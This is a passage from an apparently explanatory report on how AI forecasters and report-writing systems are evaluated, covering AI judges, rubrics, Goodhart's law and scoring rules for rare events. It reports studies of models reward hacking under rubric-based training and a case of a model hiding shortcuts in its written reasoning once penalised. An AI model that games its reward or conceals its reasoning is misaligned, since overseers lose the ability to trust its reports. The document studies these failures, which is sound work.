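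The result also depends on the measure. On ordinary correlation, which reflects the distances between ratings as well as their order, the human reviewers' ratings correlated at 0.57 with each other, while GPT-5 Pro's correlated at only 0.34 with the reviewers' average. The model's ratings tended towards the middle and differed most from the reviewers' on papers the reviewers considered very good or very bad, which are often the papers an editor or funder most wants to identify.

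The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal* describes one such paper, on forest regeneration, from an early pilot. Human reviewers put it at the 50th percentile and GPT-5 Pro put it at the 87th. When GPT-5 Pro compared the two sets of criticisms, it concluded that the AI review had covered 88% of the reviewers' concerns. One very important concern was that the study's predictive model had used information from the period it was meant to predict. The AI review only questioned whether the results would generalise, but GPT-5 Pro called this a 75% match. On another paper, the reviewers found a unit conversion error and the AI review criticised the wording of a question. GPT-5 Pro called this a 90% match. An AI judge can therefore make another AI's criticism seem much more thorough than it is.

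Two human reviews together cost The Unjournal about $1,700, including management, while a model's review costs a few dollars. At that price, a funder could use the model to screen hundreds of papers and pay experts to read the most important ones. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) supports this division of work. It found that models come close to experts in broad screening but have difficulty distinguishing finer levels of quality.

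### What agreement with experts proves

Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how often a judge can match them. In Lv and colleagues' data, two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and the team treats this as a practical upper limit for any judge. The limit could be much higher, because the judge only has to match the majority of three experts. If nearly every pair of reports divided experts about five to one, a judge that always chose the more popular report would match the majority about 92% of the time. If experts were instead evenly split on some pairs and unanimous on the rest, the limit would be about 72%. Learned rubrics, at 65.7%, could therefore be near the limit or far below it.

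An AI judge can also agree with experts without assessing the work the way they do. Earlier studies summarised in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) found that AI ratings of journal articles correlate with expert ratings about equally well whether the model reads the full text or only the title and abstract. A model that sees only the title and abstract can't check the methods, so it must rely on features that tend to accompany good research. That may work well for ordinary papers but fail on one that looks impressive and has a fatal flaw.

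Errors that a judge shares with the experts are worse, because they raise agreement. Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of reports, and the longer report is better in 60 of them. The experts choose the longer report in 55 of those 60 pairs and in 25 of the other 40, so they are right 70 times. A judge that always chooses the longer report is right only 60 times but agrees with the experts 80 times. A perfect judge agrees with them only 70 times, so an evaluator who selected judges by agreement would reject it. Such a bias is plausible, since the raters of forecasting rationales favoured longer ones.

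Agreement between AI judges has the same weakness. The only human check in RubricAtlas came from its first author, a finance graduate student, who marked 300 items without seeing the judges' verdicts. The published totals imply that the student disagreed with both judges on 31 of the 200 items where the judges agreed with each other. Some of these disagreements may be the student's mistakes, but comparing the two judges would not have flagged any of the 31 items.

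Evaluators can avoid some of this by testing judges on material where the right verdict is known. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B matched human preferences between chatbot answers 84% of the time, almost level with the best judge's 85%. But on questions with objectively correct answers, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 96% for the best judge.

An evaluator can test a judge by deliberately introducing faults into reports. When Wang and colleagues deleted the passages that answered one of the rubric's questions, the average score on that question fell by about two thirds with either judge. But missing text is easy to detect. Wu and colleagues altered the analysis and presentation of 40 reports while keeping most of the facts, producing versions that people confirmed were better, worse or equally good. CompareDR's full method correctly identified 32 of the 40 better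 versions but only 19 of the 40 worse ones, even with cut-offs chosen to suit these same reports.

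## How targets distort what they measure

CompareDR's judge failed to spot 21 of 40 reports that researchers had deliberately made worse. When a judge only ranks finished reports, such misses add some error to the ranking. But if a developer trains a system on the judge's scores, the system may learn to write reports with the faults the judge misses.

The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the popular version of his law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They distinguish a weak form, in which raising the measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the result depends on how often the measure is very wrong. For example, the report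 a judge marks highest will still be fairly good if the judge never overrates a report by more than a few points, but if there are even a few bad reports that the judge would rate highly, a system that searches hard enough for high marks will find them.

### Four ways a measure fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four causes: selection noise, extreme values, broken causal links and deliberate gaming.

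Picking the system with the best score tends to overstate its quality even when nobody cheats, because a measured score combines true quality with luck. Suppose a developer tests 100 equally good systems, each with a true Brier score of 0.20 (lower is better), and chance moves each measured score by about 0.01 (one standard deviation). The best measured score will typically be about 0.175. If the systems' true scores also vary by 0.01, the best measured score will be about 0.165, but the system that achieved it will have a true score of about 0.182, so half of its apparent lead over the average is luck. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest form of target distortion to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. In the second example, that means halving the leader's margin over the average. Every imperfect measure has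 some noise, and the developer has to know how much to make this correction.

A pattern may not hold for values far outside the range in which people observed it. A human analyst's report with thirty sources is probably better researched than one with three. But FutureSearch's system listed 212 sources after working for five minutes on a forecast about colds, and at that level the number of sources is a poor indicator of how carefully anyone weighed them.

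A measure loses its link to quality when someone changes the measure without changing what used to produce it. Good human forecasters tend to cite facts and past cases, probably because they are careful and know the subject. When Schoenegger and colleagues told language models to start from a base rate, the instruction produced the habit without the care or knowledge behind it, and the models' accuracy barely changed.

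In deliberate gaming, someone distorts a measure to serve a goal of their own. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes how a group called Delphi Analytica released a fake poll in 2017 that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. The hoaxers may have wanted attention more than money, but anyone using that day's price as a probability, or as a benchmark for an AI system, had a distorted figure.

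*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that selection noise doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Both points are reasonable, but the categories help an evaluator choose a remedy. Asking more questions reduces selection noise, while gaming usually calls for changing the rules.

### Contests that reward bold guesses

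Suppose a contest has twenty questions that all depend on one election, and each of the two parties has an even chance of winning. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler picks a party and answers every question as if that party were certain to win. The gambler scores a perfect 0 if the party wins and 1 if it loses, for an average of 0.5, which is twice as bad as the honest score. Yet the gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time. If at least one gambler backs each party, the honest forecaster can never come first.

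The Brier score is still proper here, but the prize for first place gives forecasters a different aim. The gamble also depends on the questions being correlated. If they were twenty independent coin tosses, a forecaster who gave each one a probability of 0% or 100% would need at least 16 right to beat a score of 0.25, which happens about 0.6% of the time.

Paleka and colleagues work through a milder case, in which a hidden event makes every question either two-thirds or one-third likely. A forecaster who says 67% on every question gets an average log score of 0.64 if they guessed the event correctly and 0.87 if they didn't. A forecaster who honestly says 50% gets 0.69 either way, which is better than the bold forecaster's average of 0.75. With enough questions, though, a bold forecaster who guessed the event correctly will almost certainly beat the honest one.

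Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". Sempere and Lawsen estimated the benefit of misreporting forecasts by simulating contests with five numerical questions and 30 rivals. A forecaster who knew and reported the true distribution for every question finished in the top three 13.46% of the time. Misstating the spread on two questions raised this to 17.3%, though that figure is the best of many settings they tried, so it is probably slightly inflated by chance. In a simulation with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled forecasters who moved their most uncertain forecast to 0% or 100% reached the top five most often. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached it least often, behind even a group with much larger errors.

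Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current AI forecasters gamble like this, because the forecasters' answers are not very consistent with one another. A leaderboard can reward such gambles even when nobody makes them deliberately. If a hundred developers enter systems, some systems will happen to lean towards one party and some towards the other, and those that leaned towards the winner will fill the top places after the election. One election can settle dozens of questions, so luck affects the ranking more, and the top system is more overrated, than the number of questions would suggest.

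To reduce this effect, Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that no single event affects every result. Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores. Forecasters then gain by improving their expected score, provided the number of tickets rises with the score in the right way.

### Flaws in the platforms' own rules

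A forecaster can also improve their average score by avoiding hard questions. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 can protect it by skipping a question with a true probability of 30%, even if they know that probability exactly, because an honest answer has an expected score of 0.21, which is worse. Sempere and Lawsen show that any forecast between 40% and 60% would worsen this person's average whatever the outcome. A benchmark can prevent this by requiring every entrant to answer every question.

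They also found that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open was improper in 2021. The site averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the life of a question, but if the question resolved early, the days up to that point counted as its whole life. Say an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". A forecaster who reports p for two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected score of

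0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p²

An honest forecast of 10% gives a score of about 0.081, while the best report, 74%, gives about 0.026. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and that its professional superforecasters used a platform with a proper scoring rule. The fix is to weight each score by the share of the planned period that it covers.

Contests can also discourage forecasters from sharing their reasoning, because explaining a good idea helps their rivals. Nine of Metaculus's top ten forecasters in 2021 had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they began commenting less after realising that sharing was against their interest, especially in tournaments with cash prizes.

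### Training on different proper scoring rules

Developers can apply much more pressure than a contest does by training a model directly on its scores. To test whether the choice of proper scoring rule matters, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained five copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved questions, using a different rule for each copy, and tested them on 965 others (*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, August 2026).

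Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and two rules from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on decision thresholds at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on thresholds near 50%. In the table, the calibration gap is the average absolute difference between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The last column gives the chance that the model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't.

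| Rule used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration gap | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 73.7% |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 72.5% |

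All five scoring rules have the same ideal answer, the true probability. The models differed because training moves them toward that answer indirectly. For each question, the model produces eight forecasts, and the training program scores them against the one outcome that occurred. It then makes the model more likely to repeat forecasts that scored better than the group's average and less likely to repeat the others. The size of each adjustment depends on the gaps between the scores, which depend on the rule.

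When an event happens, a forecast of 5% scores 1.61 better than one of 1% under the log score, while 54% scores only 0.08 better than 50%, a ratio of about 21 to 1. Under the Brier score, the gaps are 0.078 and 0.038, a ratio of 2 to 1. Training on the log score therefore concentrates on correcting confident mistakes, and the two models have learned different things after only 200 training steps. Beta(8,8) hardly distinguishes between low probabilities, which probably hurt its results on a test where only 28.5% of the events happened.

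The training method can also undermine a proper scoring rule. One common method divides the rewards by their spread within each group and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Turtel and colleagues removed both features because either one could reward something other than an honest probability.

Small gaps in the table mean little. When the team trained the log and Brier versions three times each, the log version had the better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and kept its lead in average calibration, while the two versions ranked pairs equally well. In a statistical breakdown of the errors, Brier training consistently produced forecasts that drew more on relevant information, while log training produced forecasts with less bias and less random scatter. Averaging several runs removes much of the scatter, so the Brier version may suit a system that combines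 many forecasts. However, the Brier version wrote more than twice as much text per question in the main test, and the extra reasoning may account for some of the difference.

Training on outcomes improved the model's performance on questions it had not trained on, whichever rule the team chose.

### Training reports against rubrics and judges

A system that writes reports usually has no outcomes to train on, so an AI judge supplies the reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a typical training reward, in which the judge marks each criterion from 0 to 4 and a weighted average combines the marks into one number. Correct formatting, good citations and enough searching raise the reward.

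Developers expect precise criteria to make a reward harder to exploit. *DR Tulu* (2025) argues that concrete items leave less room for a judge's biases. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a stricter policy of rewarding a report only for criteria it met in full, because judges agreed less with one another and with human experts on whether a report had partly met a criterion.

Training a model on rubric scores can go wrong when the judge applying the rubrics is weak. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) applying the rubrics. Three leading models then checked the judges' decisions. With the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose during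 training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. In a third of the false credits, the criterion required two things and the judge gave credit for only one.

Even with the strong judge, higher rubric scores didn't mean better answers overall. On the medical questions, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it. Without the rubric, ratings on a seven-point scale rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

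Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight was on including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

The study shows that these changes occurred together, but not that the weights caused them. Judges without a rubric have biases too, and those tested by Lukassen and colleagues marked down padded answers. A dislike of length could explain part of the preference for the original model, but it probably doesn't explain all of the fall in factual correctness.

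In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge by adding 0.5 to its ordinary score when an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. They then trained a small model using the total as its reward. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, and it began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, presumably because training reinforced both together. In the other two settings, the model never learned to exploit the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

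Some of the damage was severe. The untrained model scored 42.8 on a test of health answers. Ordinary training raised the score to 47.4, but training with a bonus of 0.5 for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. This matches the strong form of Goodhart's law. Real judges' biases may do less harm, because the bonus was very large. The team counted any ordinary score above 0.5 as success.

The harm can also be hard to notice. A model trained with the self-praise bonus to follow instructions scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after ordinary training. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers (10.5 against 8.5), so a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have chosen the model that was worse at following instructions.

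Better rubrics can still improve reports. Lv and colleagues trained AI systems to write reports, and those trained with rubrics learned from experts' choices scored higher on every dimension of DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark, than those trained with general rubrics or rubrics written by GPT-5. But AI judges mark that benchmark too, so some of the gain may reflect preferences the judges share. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training. It also describes a method that drops a random set of criteria at each step, so the system never trains on the same rubric twice.

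Pressure on a model's written reasoning can make the reasoning less informative. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that it had accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed fewer shortcuts, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### The drift towards persuasion

Forethought fears that the same process could make analysis more convincing without making it more accurate, and calls this epistemic misalignment. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

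1. Developers who want to make analysis excellent, and not merely useful, need a signal of quality to optimise.
2. For much analysis no event provides that signal, so it has to come from the approval of readers or AI judges.
3. Approval depends on how convincing a text is as well as on whether it is right, and readers often can't separate the two.
4. Optimisation raises approval in whichever way is easiest, and beyond some point it is easier to make a text more convincing than more correct.
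5. Because readers can't see the difference, their approval does nothing to correct the drift.

So heavily optimised analysis will become persuasive at the expense of truth, possibly without anyone noticing and even if no AI system intends it. Forethought's most serious example is a society that relies on bad philosophy and, as a result, hands over its future to digital minds that are not conscious or mistreats conscious ones.

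There is good evidence that readers reward the wrong things. The raters of forecasting rationales gave much higher marks to longer ones, although length had almost no relation to accuracy. The fourth premise, which Forethought leaves largely implicit, is less certain, because being right is often the easiest way to convince a competent reader. While that is true, optimising for approval also improves accuracy. But the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained scored higher on the rubric while making more false claims.

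The last step is the weakest. In both 2026 experiments, other judges or tests detected the decline, so a developer could have caught it by checking with a measure not used in training. Such a check may not work for questions such as whether a digital mind is conscious, because every available reader may be persuaded by the same bad argument. Forethought's warning is most convincing for such questions, but it is also hardest to test there.

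### Whether forecasting is "ungameable"

Bosse and colleagues call forecasting a "robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence". They are right that a persuasive rationale doesn't change who wins an election. Forethought also considers forecasting less exposed to epistemic misalignment. It makes an exception for forecasts that influence the events they predict, but thinks this would become a serious problem only if people trusted AI forecasters a great deal.

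Forecasters can manipulate their scores more easily than the events they forecast. They can gamble on a cause shared by several questions, skip hard questions, exploit an improper scoring rule or mistakes in the recorded answers, or copy the market price. A score can fairly be called "ungameable" only if forecasters must answer every question in a large and varied live set, and if their reward depends on their average under a proper scoring rule rather than on finishing first on a leaderboard.

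### Whether expert review escapes the law

An expert can reject a report for a fault that nobody listed, so developers can't optimise a system for expert review as easily as for a fixed rubric. But experts have predictable tastes, and developers can optimise for those. For example, GPT-5 won more of GDPval's comparisons after it was prompted to check its formatting.

The expense of expert review has protected it from Goodhart effects so far. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that these effects matter more as the power directed at a measure grows, and human reviewers can't supply enough verdicts for heavy training. Turtel and colleagues' training runs each used about 51,000 scored forecasts. At GDPval's time and cost per review, that many expert verdicts would take about 93,000 hours and cost $4.4 million.

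A judge trained on experts' choices removes that limit. A developer can collect a few thousand verdicts, train a judge to imitate them, and then run a system against the judge as often as the computing budget allows. The system will learn whatever the experts reliably reward, including length or polish if they tend to favor those. If the same experts later review the system's reports, their approval will be weaker evidence of quality than before. To keep expert review useful, the developer would need some reviewers whose verdicts have never been used to train a system or a judge.

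## Scoring forecasts of rare events

A system trained or chosen on an average score improves mostly on the questions that most affect that score, and rare events hardly affect it. A banking crisis may matter more to a client than everything else they asked about that year, but it counts as only one question in the average, and in most years the answer is "no".

### How little rare events count

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with 100 questions, half about events with a 50% chance of happening, such as a close election, and half about events with a 5% chance. The table gives expected Brier scores for three forecasters.

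| Forecaster | Even questions | Rare events | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Perfect on rare events, base rate on the rest | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Better on even questions, base rate on rare events | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The third forecaster wins easily without knowing anything about which rare events will happen. A calibrated forecaster would score 0.15 on the even questions by sorting them into one group at 82% and another at 18%. A cruder split, into 72% and 28%, would be enough to match the second forecaster's total. A developer who wants a higher place on a leaderboard therefore has more reason to work on the even questions than on the rare events.

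The log score gives rare events a little more weight than the Brier score does. Perfect foresight about a 1% event improves the expected Brier score 4% as much as perfect foresight about a 50% event, compared with 8% for the log score.

### How many questions it takes

An evaluator can report scores on rare events separately, as long as someone labels the events as rare before the outcomes are known. But there must be enough of these events to tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

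Say that events of some kind happen 1% of the time. One forecaster always says 1% and another always says 0.1%. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe the usual test for comparing two forecasters. Let d be the average difference between their scores, s the standard deviation of that difference on a single question, and n the number of independent questions. The test statistic is

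t = √n × d/s

and the difference is significant at the 95% level if t is above 1.96. The number of questions at which the expected difference reaches that level is therefore n = (1.96 × s/d)².

| Lead of the 1% forecaster | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| If the event happens (1%) | 2.303 | 0.0179 |
| If it does not (99%) | −0.00905 | −0.000099 |
| Average, d | 0.0141 | 0.000081 |
| Standard deviation, s | 0.230 | 0.00179 |
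| Questions needed, n | about 1,000 | about 1,900 |

The standard deviation is the gap between the first two rows multiplied by √(0.01 × 0.99). Under the log score, for example, it is 2.312 × 0.0995, or 0.230.

Tests of these sizes would still miss the difference about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the evaluator needs about 2,100 questions under the log score and 3,800 under the Brier score. With only 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0.1% scores better under both rules.

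Counting events is a more direct test than comparing average scores, and it needs far less data. If the true probability were 0.1%, two or more events would happen in 350 questions less than 5% of the time. If it were 1%, two or more would happen 87% of the time. Seeing two or more events is therefore evidence that the forecaster who said 0.1% was overconfident, although it doesn't show that 1% is exactly right.

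All of these figures depend on the questions being independent. An evaluator might find a thousand fairly independent questions about whether particular small companies will go bankrupt, but could not find that many independent questions about pandemics.

### Judging only the disasters

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. Lerch and colleagues cite the praise for economists who predicted the 2008 financial crisis, and the trial that followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists.

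If evaluators score only the cases in which a disaster occurred, a forecast of p gets a Brier score of (1 − p)², so forecasters do best by reporting 100%, whatever they believe. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. Weighting disasters more heavily than other cases has a milder form of this effect. If each disaster counts w times as much, a forecaster who believes the probability is q gets the best expected score by reporting wq/(wq + 1 − q). With a weight of 99, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% does best by reporting 50%.

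Forecasts of numbers have the same problem. Lerch and colleagues simulated a quantity with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in which a third of the variance was predictable. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, and a second forecaster knew only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" also knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table shows each forecaster's average CRPS (the Brier score summed over all thresholds), where lower is better.

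| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes only | All cases, high thresholds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on the highest outcomes. When the outcome was 2, the perfect forecaster's central estimate averaged 0.67, because most of what makes an outcome so high is unpredictable. The extremist's averaged 3.17, which is slightly closer to 2. If more of the variation had been predictable, the perfect forecaster would have done best on the extreme cases too.

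*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, which leads the manager to ask whether the demand forecast was good. If the manager asks only on such days, even a well-calibrated forecast will look too low. An expert who reads an AI system's rationales only for crises that happened will be misled in the same way.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing cases based on what people knew or said beforehand. For example, they can safely take all the events to which a system gave at least a 20% chance and check how many happened.

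### Weighted scores and tail calibration

A weighted scoring rule can emphasise extremes without rewarding the extremist, if the weights apply to thresholds and not to outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

which is the ordinary CRPS with a weight w(x) on each threshold x. Take a food importer who worries only about dock strikes longer than 21 days, and a forecast that gives equal chances to 7, 14 and 28 days. With a weight of 1 on thresholds above 21 days and 0 on the rest, the forecast scores (2/3)² × 7, or 3.1 days, if the strike lasts 28 days. If the strike lasts 14 days, the score is (1/3)² × 7, or 0.8 days, so a false alarm also costs something. The last column of the table above uses weights of this kind, and the extremist is again the worst.

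In that column, though, the perfect forecaster beats the long-run distribution by only 0.018 to 0.019. Weighting doesn't create more extreme events, and it discards information from ordinary cases. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests using the plain log score were much better at identifying the correct forecast than tests using weights on extreme values. Ordinary cases helped there because one forecast was exactly right and the other was wrong about ordinary values as well as extreme ones. They can't reveal the errors of a forecaster who is wrong only about extremes.

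Risk managers often need an alarm that is either on or off, and the common measures of alarms break down as events become rarer. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, shows that the probability at which an alarm should sound, according to measures such as accuracy, drifts towards 0% or 100%. The alarm then sounds always or never. He proposes instead

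hit rate / (α × false-alarm rate + 1 − α)

where the hit rate is the share of events that trigger the alarm, the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that do, and α expresses how much the user minds false alarms. This score doesn't depend on how common the event is, which is also its weakness. An alarm that catches 90% of events and sounds for 1% of non-events gives about one false alarm per event caught when events happen 1% of the time. When they happen one time in a million, it gives about 11,000, but its score is the same. Nikolopoulos justifies this by assuming that a missed event costs more the rarer it is, which may suit a bank regulator but not an emergency service that has to answer every alarm.

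Tail calibration is the reliability of a forecaster's probabilities for extreme values. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a given threshold. Values must exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and those that do must exceed it by as much as the forecasts imply. A forecaster who always predicts extremes would fail the first condition. If a system gives each strike a 2% chance of lasting longer than 60 days, then 2% of strikes should last that long, and the distribution of their durations beyond 60 days should match the forecast.

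Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee tail calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out over the whole range. Wessel and colleagues tested three kinds of model for UK wind speeds, from simple statistical ones to neural networks that generate possible outcomes. None was tail calibrated, and the more flexible models did no better. Adding a penalty for poor tail calibration during training improved forecasts of extreme winds but made forecasts worse overall. Checking the second condition takes a lot of data, since a thousand forecasts with a 1% event rate provide only about ten cases.

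### Growth that suddenly stops

In May 2026, Merrill, Lee and Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute reported that more capable language models can be worse at forecasting extremes. *Is Capability a Liability?* covers up to 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranks them by a general capability index that combines many benchmarks. The models forecast each future value by giving five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. The table shows the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, as measured by CRPS, so a negative number means more capable models did worse.

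| Series | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv strategy game, furthest turns | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Straight-line growth with the same kind of crash | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |
| US influenza, recent seasons | +0.14 | Not significant (p = 0.50) |

More capable models did better on short-range forecasts in the game (correlation +0.67) but worse on long-range ones. The reversal came from quantities that often collapse, such as a civilization's treasury, which fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of games. The correlation stayed positive at long range for the number of technologies, which can't fall.

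To find the cause, the team simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed the trend. The models received 60 steps of growth as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. More capable models were better at detecting the exponential pattern and extended it further. The 90th percentile of their forecasts rose with the trend while the 10th percentile barely moved, so their forecasts were the furthest off when the growth stopped. When growth was linear, extending the trend led to much smaller errors, and the more capable models did better even though the numbers still crashed.

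Brier scores on yes-or-no questions did not reveal the problem. More capable models scored better (+0.45) on questions about the same games, such as whether a treasury would be larger than at the start. The result was similar (+0.50) when the team derived yes-or-no forecasts from the models' own distributions for the quantities that often fall. On measles, capability made little difference to the Brier score.

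For example, suppose there are 100 cases this week, and two models each give a 30% chance that there will be fewer than 100 in five months. Cases fall to 50, so both models have a Brier score of 0.49. But one model's 90th percentile was 1,000 cases and the other's was 100,000. For every threshold between those numbers, the second model gave at least a 10% chance of a higher value, which adds at least 0.1² × 99,000, or 990 cases, to its CRPS.

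CRPS has no upper limit, so a few wild forecasts can determine a model's average. Five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases on the 20-week measles forecasts. The correlations therefore partly reflect the size of the models' worst errors, and may be weak evidence about a typical forecast.

The measles result is the most relevant to real forecasting. It uses 1,339 seasons in individual states and territories from 1928 to 1962, which the researchers did not select by outcome. The same reversal appeared for COVID-19, US house prices before the 2008 crisis and hyperinflation, but the researchers chose those cases because growth had stopped. This is close to the forecaster's dilemma in reverse, since any model that predicts continued growth will look bad on cases where it stopped. In the measles data, the more capable models' high estimates matched the large outbreaks better but scored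 worse on the more numerous ordinary seasons, so someone who reviewed only the worst outbreaks might well prefer those models.

The influenza result fits the explanation, because even the most explosive historical flu epidemics overshot far less than the worst measles outbreaks. But the support is weak, because a test with 27 models could find no effect even if there were a modest one, and the test on historical flu had only seven models.

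Telling the models what the numbers represented had mixed effects. When the models were given the country and start date, the correlation for COVID-19 changed from −0.49 to +0.39. The correlation for hyperinflation didn't change, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still extrapolated the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. A reviewer who gave credit for considering the alternative would have approved of that rationale.

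Most of these tests used models on their own, with little reasoning and no web search. In the game, the reversal was stronger (−0.56) when models used their usual reasoning, so more reasoning may not help. A full forecasting system that researches past epidemics might do better. Merrill, Lee and Karger recommend scoring whole distributions with CRPS or the log score, or using the Brier score at several high thresholds.

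### Record heat, cold and wind

AI weather models, unlike the language models, predict too few extremes. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three of them with HRES, a physics-based model from the European weather centre ECMWF. The October study used forecasts for 2022, from one to ten days ahead, and counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond anything seen at that place in that month from 1979 to 2017. For heat, the results were:

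| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were wrong | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The AI models' forecasts are cautious probably because developers typically train the models to minimise squared or absolute error, which favours central estimates. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39°C. That forecast falls short of a 40°C record, even though there is a 50% chance of 42°C.

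Which model ranks best depends on the score. When Biegert and colleagues averaged errors only over cases in which a record occurred, HRES generally did best on heat, cold and wind. That average is subject to the forecaster's dilemma because it leaves out HRES's many false alarms. When they used a threshold-weighted squared error, which counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer range.

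The second score is also biased, because it penalises false alarms more than misses. If the record is 40°C, the score deducts 1 point for a forecast of 39°C when the temperature reaches 41°C, but 3 points for a forecast of 41°C when it reaches only 39°C. A city would want the opposite weighting, because opening cooling centres on a false alarm wastes some money, while missing a heatwave may lead to deaths.

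Biegert and colleagues also separated calibration from discrimination and found that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained slightly less. The models differed mostly in calibration, so a user could correct much of the difference by learning how often a record follows when a model predicts, say, 39°C. The study covers a single year, and its margins of error were calculated as if neighbouring places and successive days were independent, so small gaps between models may be due to chance.

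### The 5% forecast that came true

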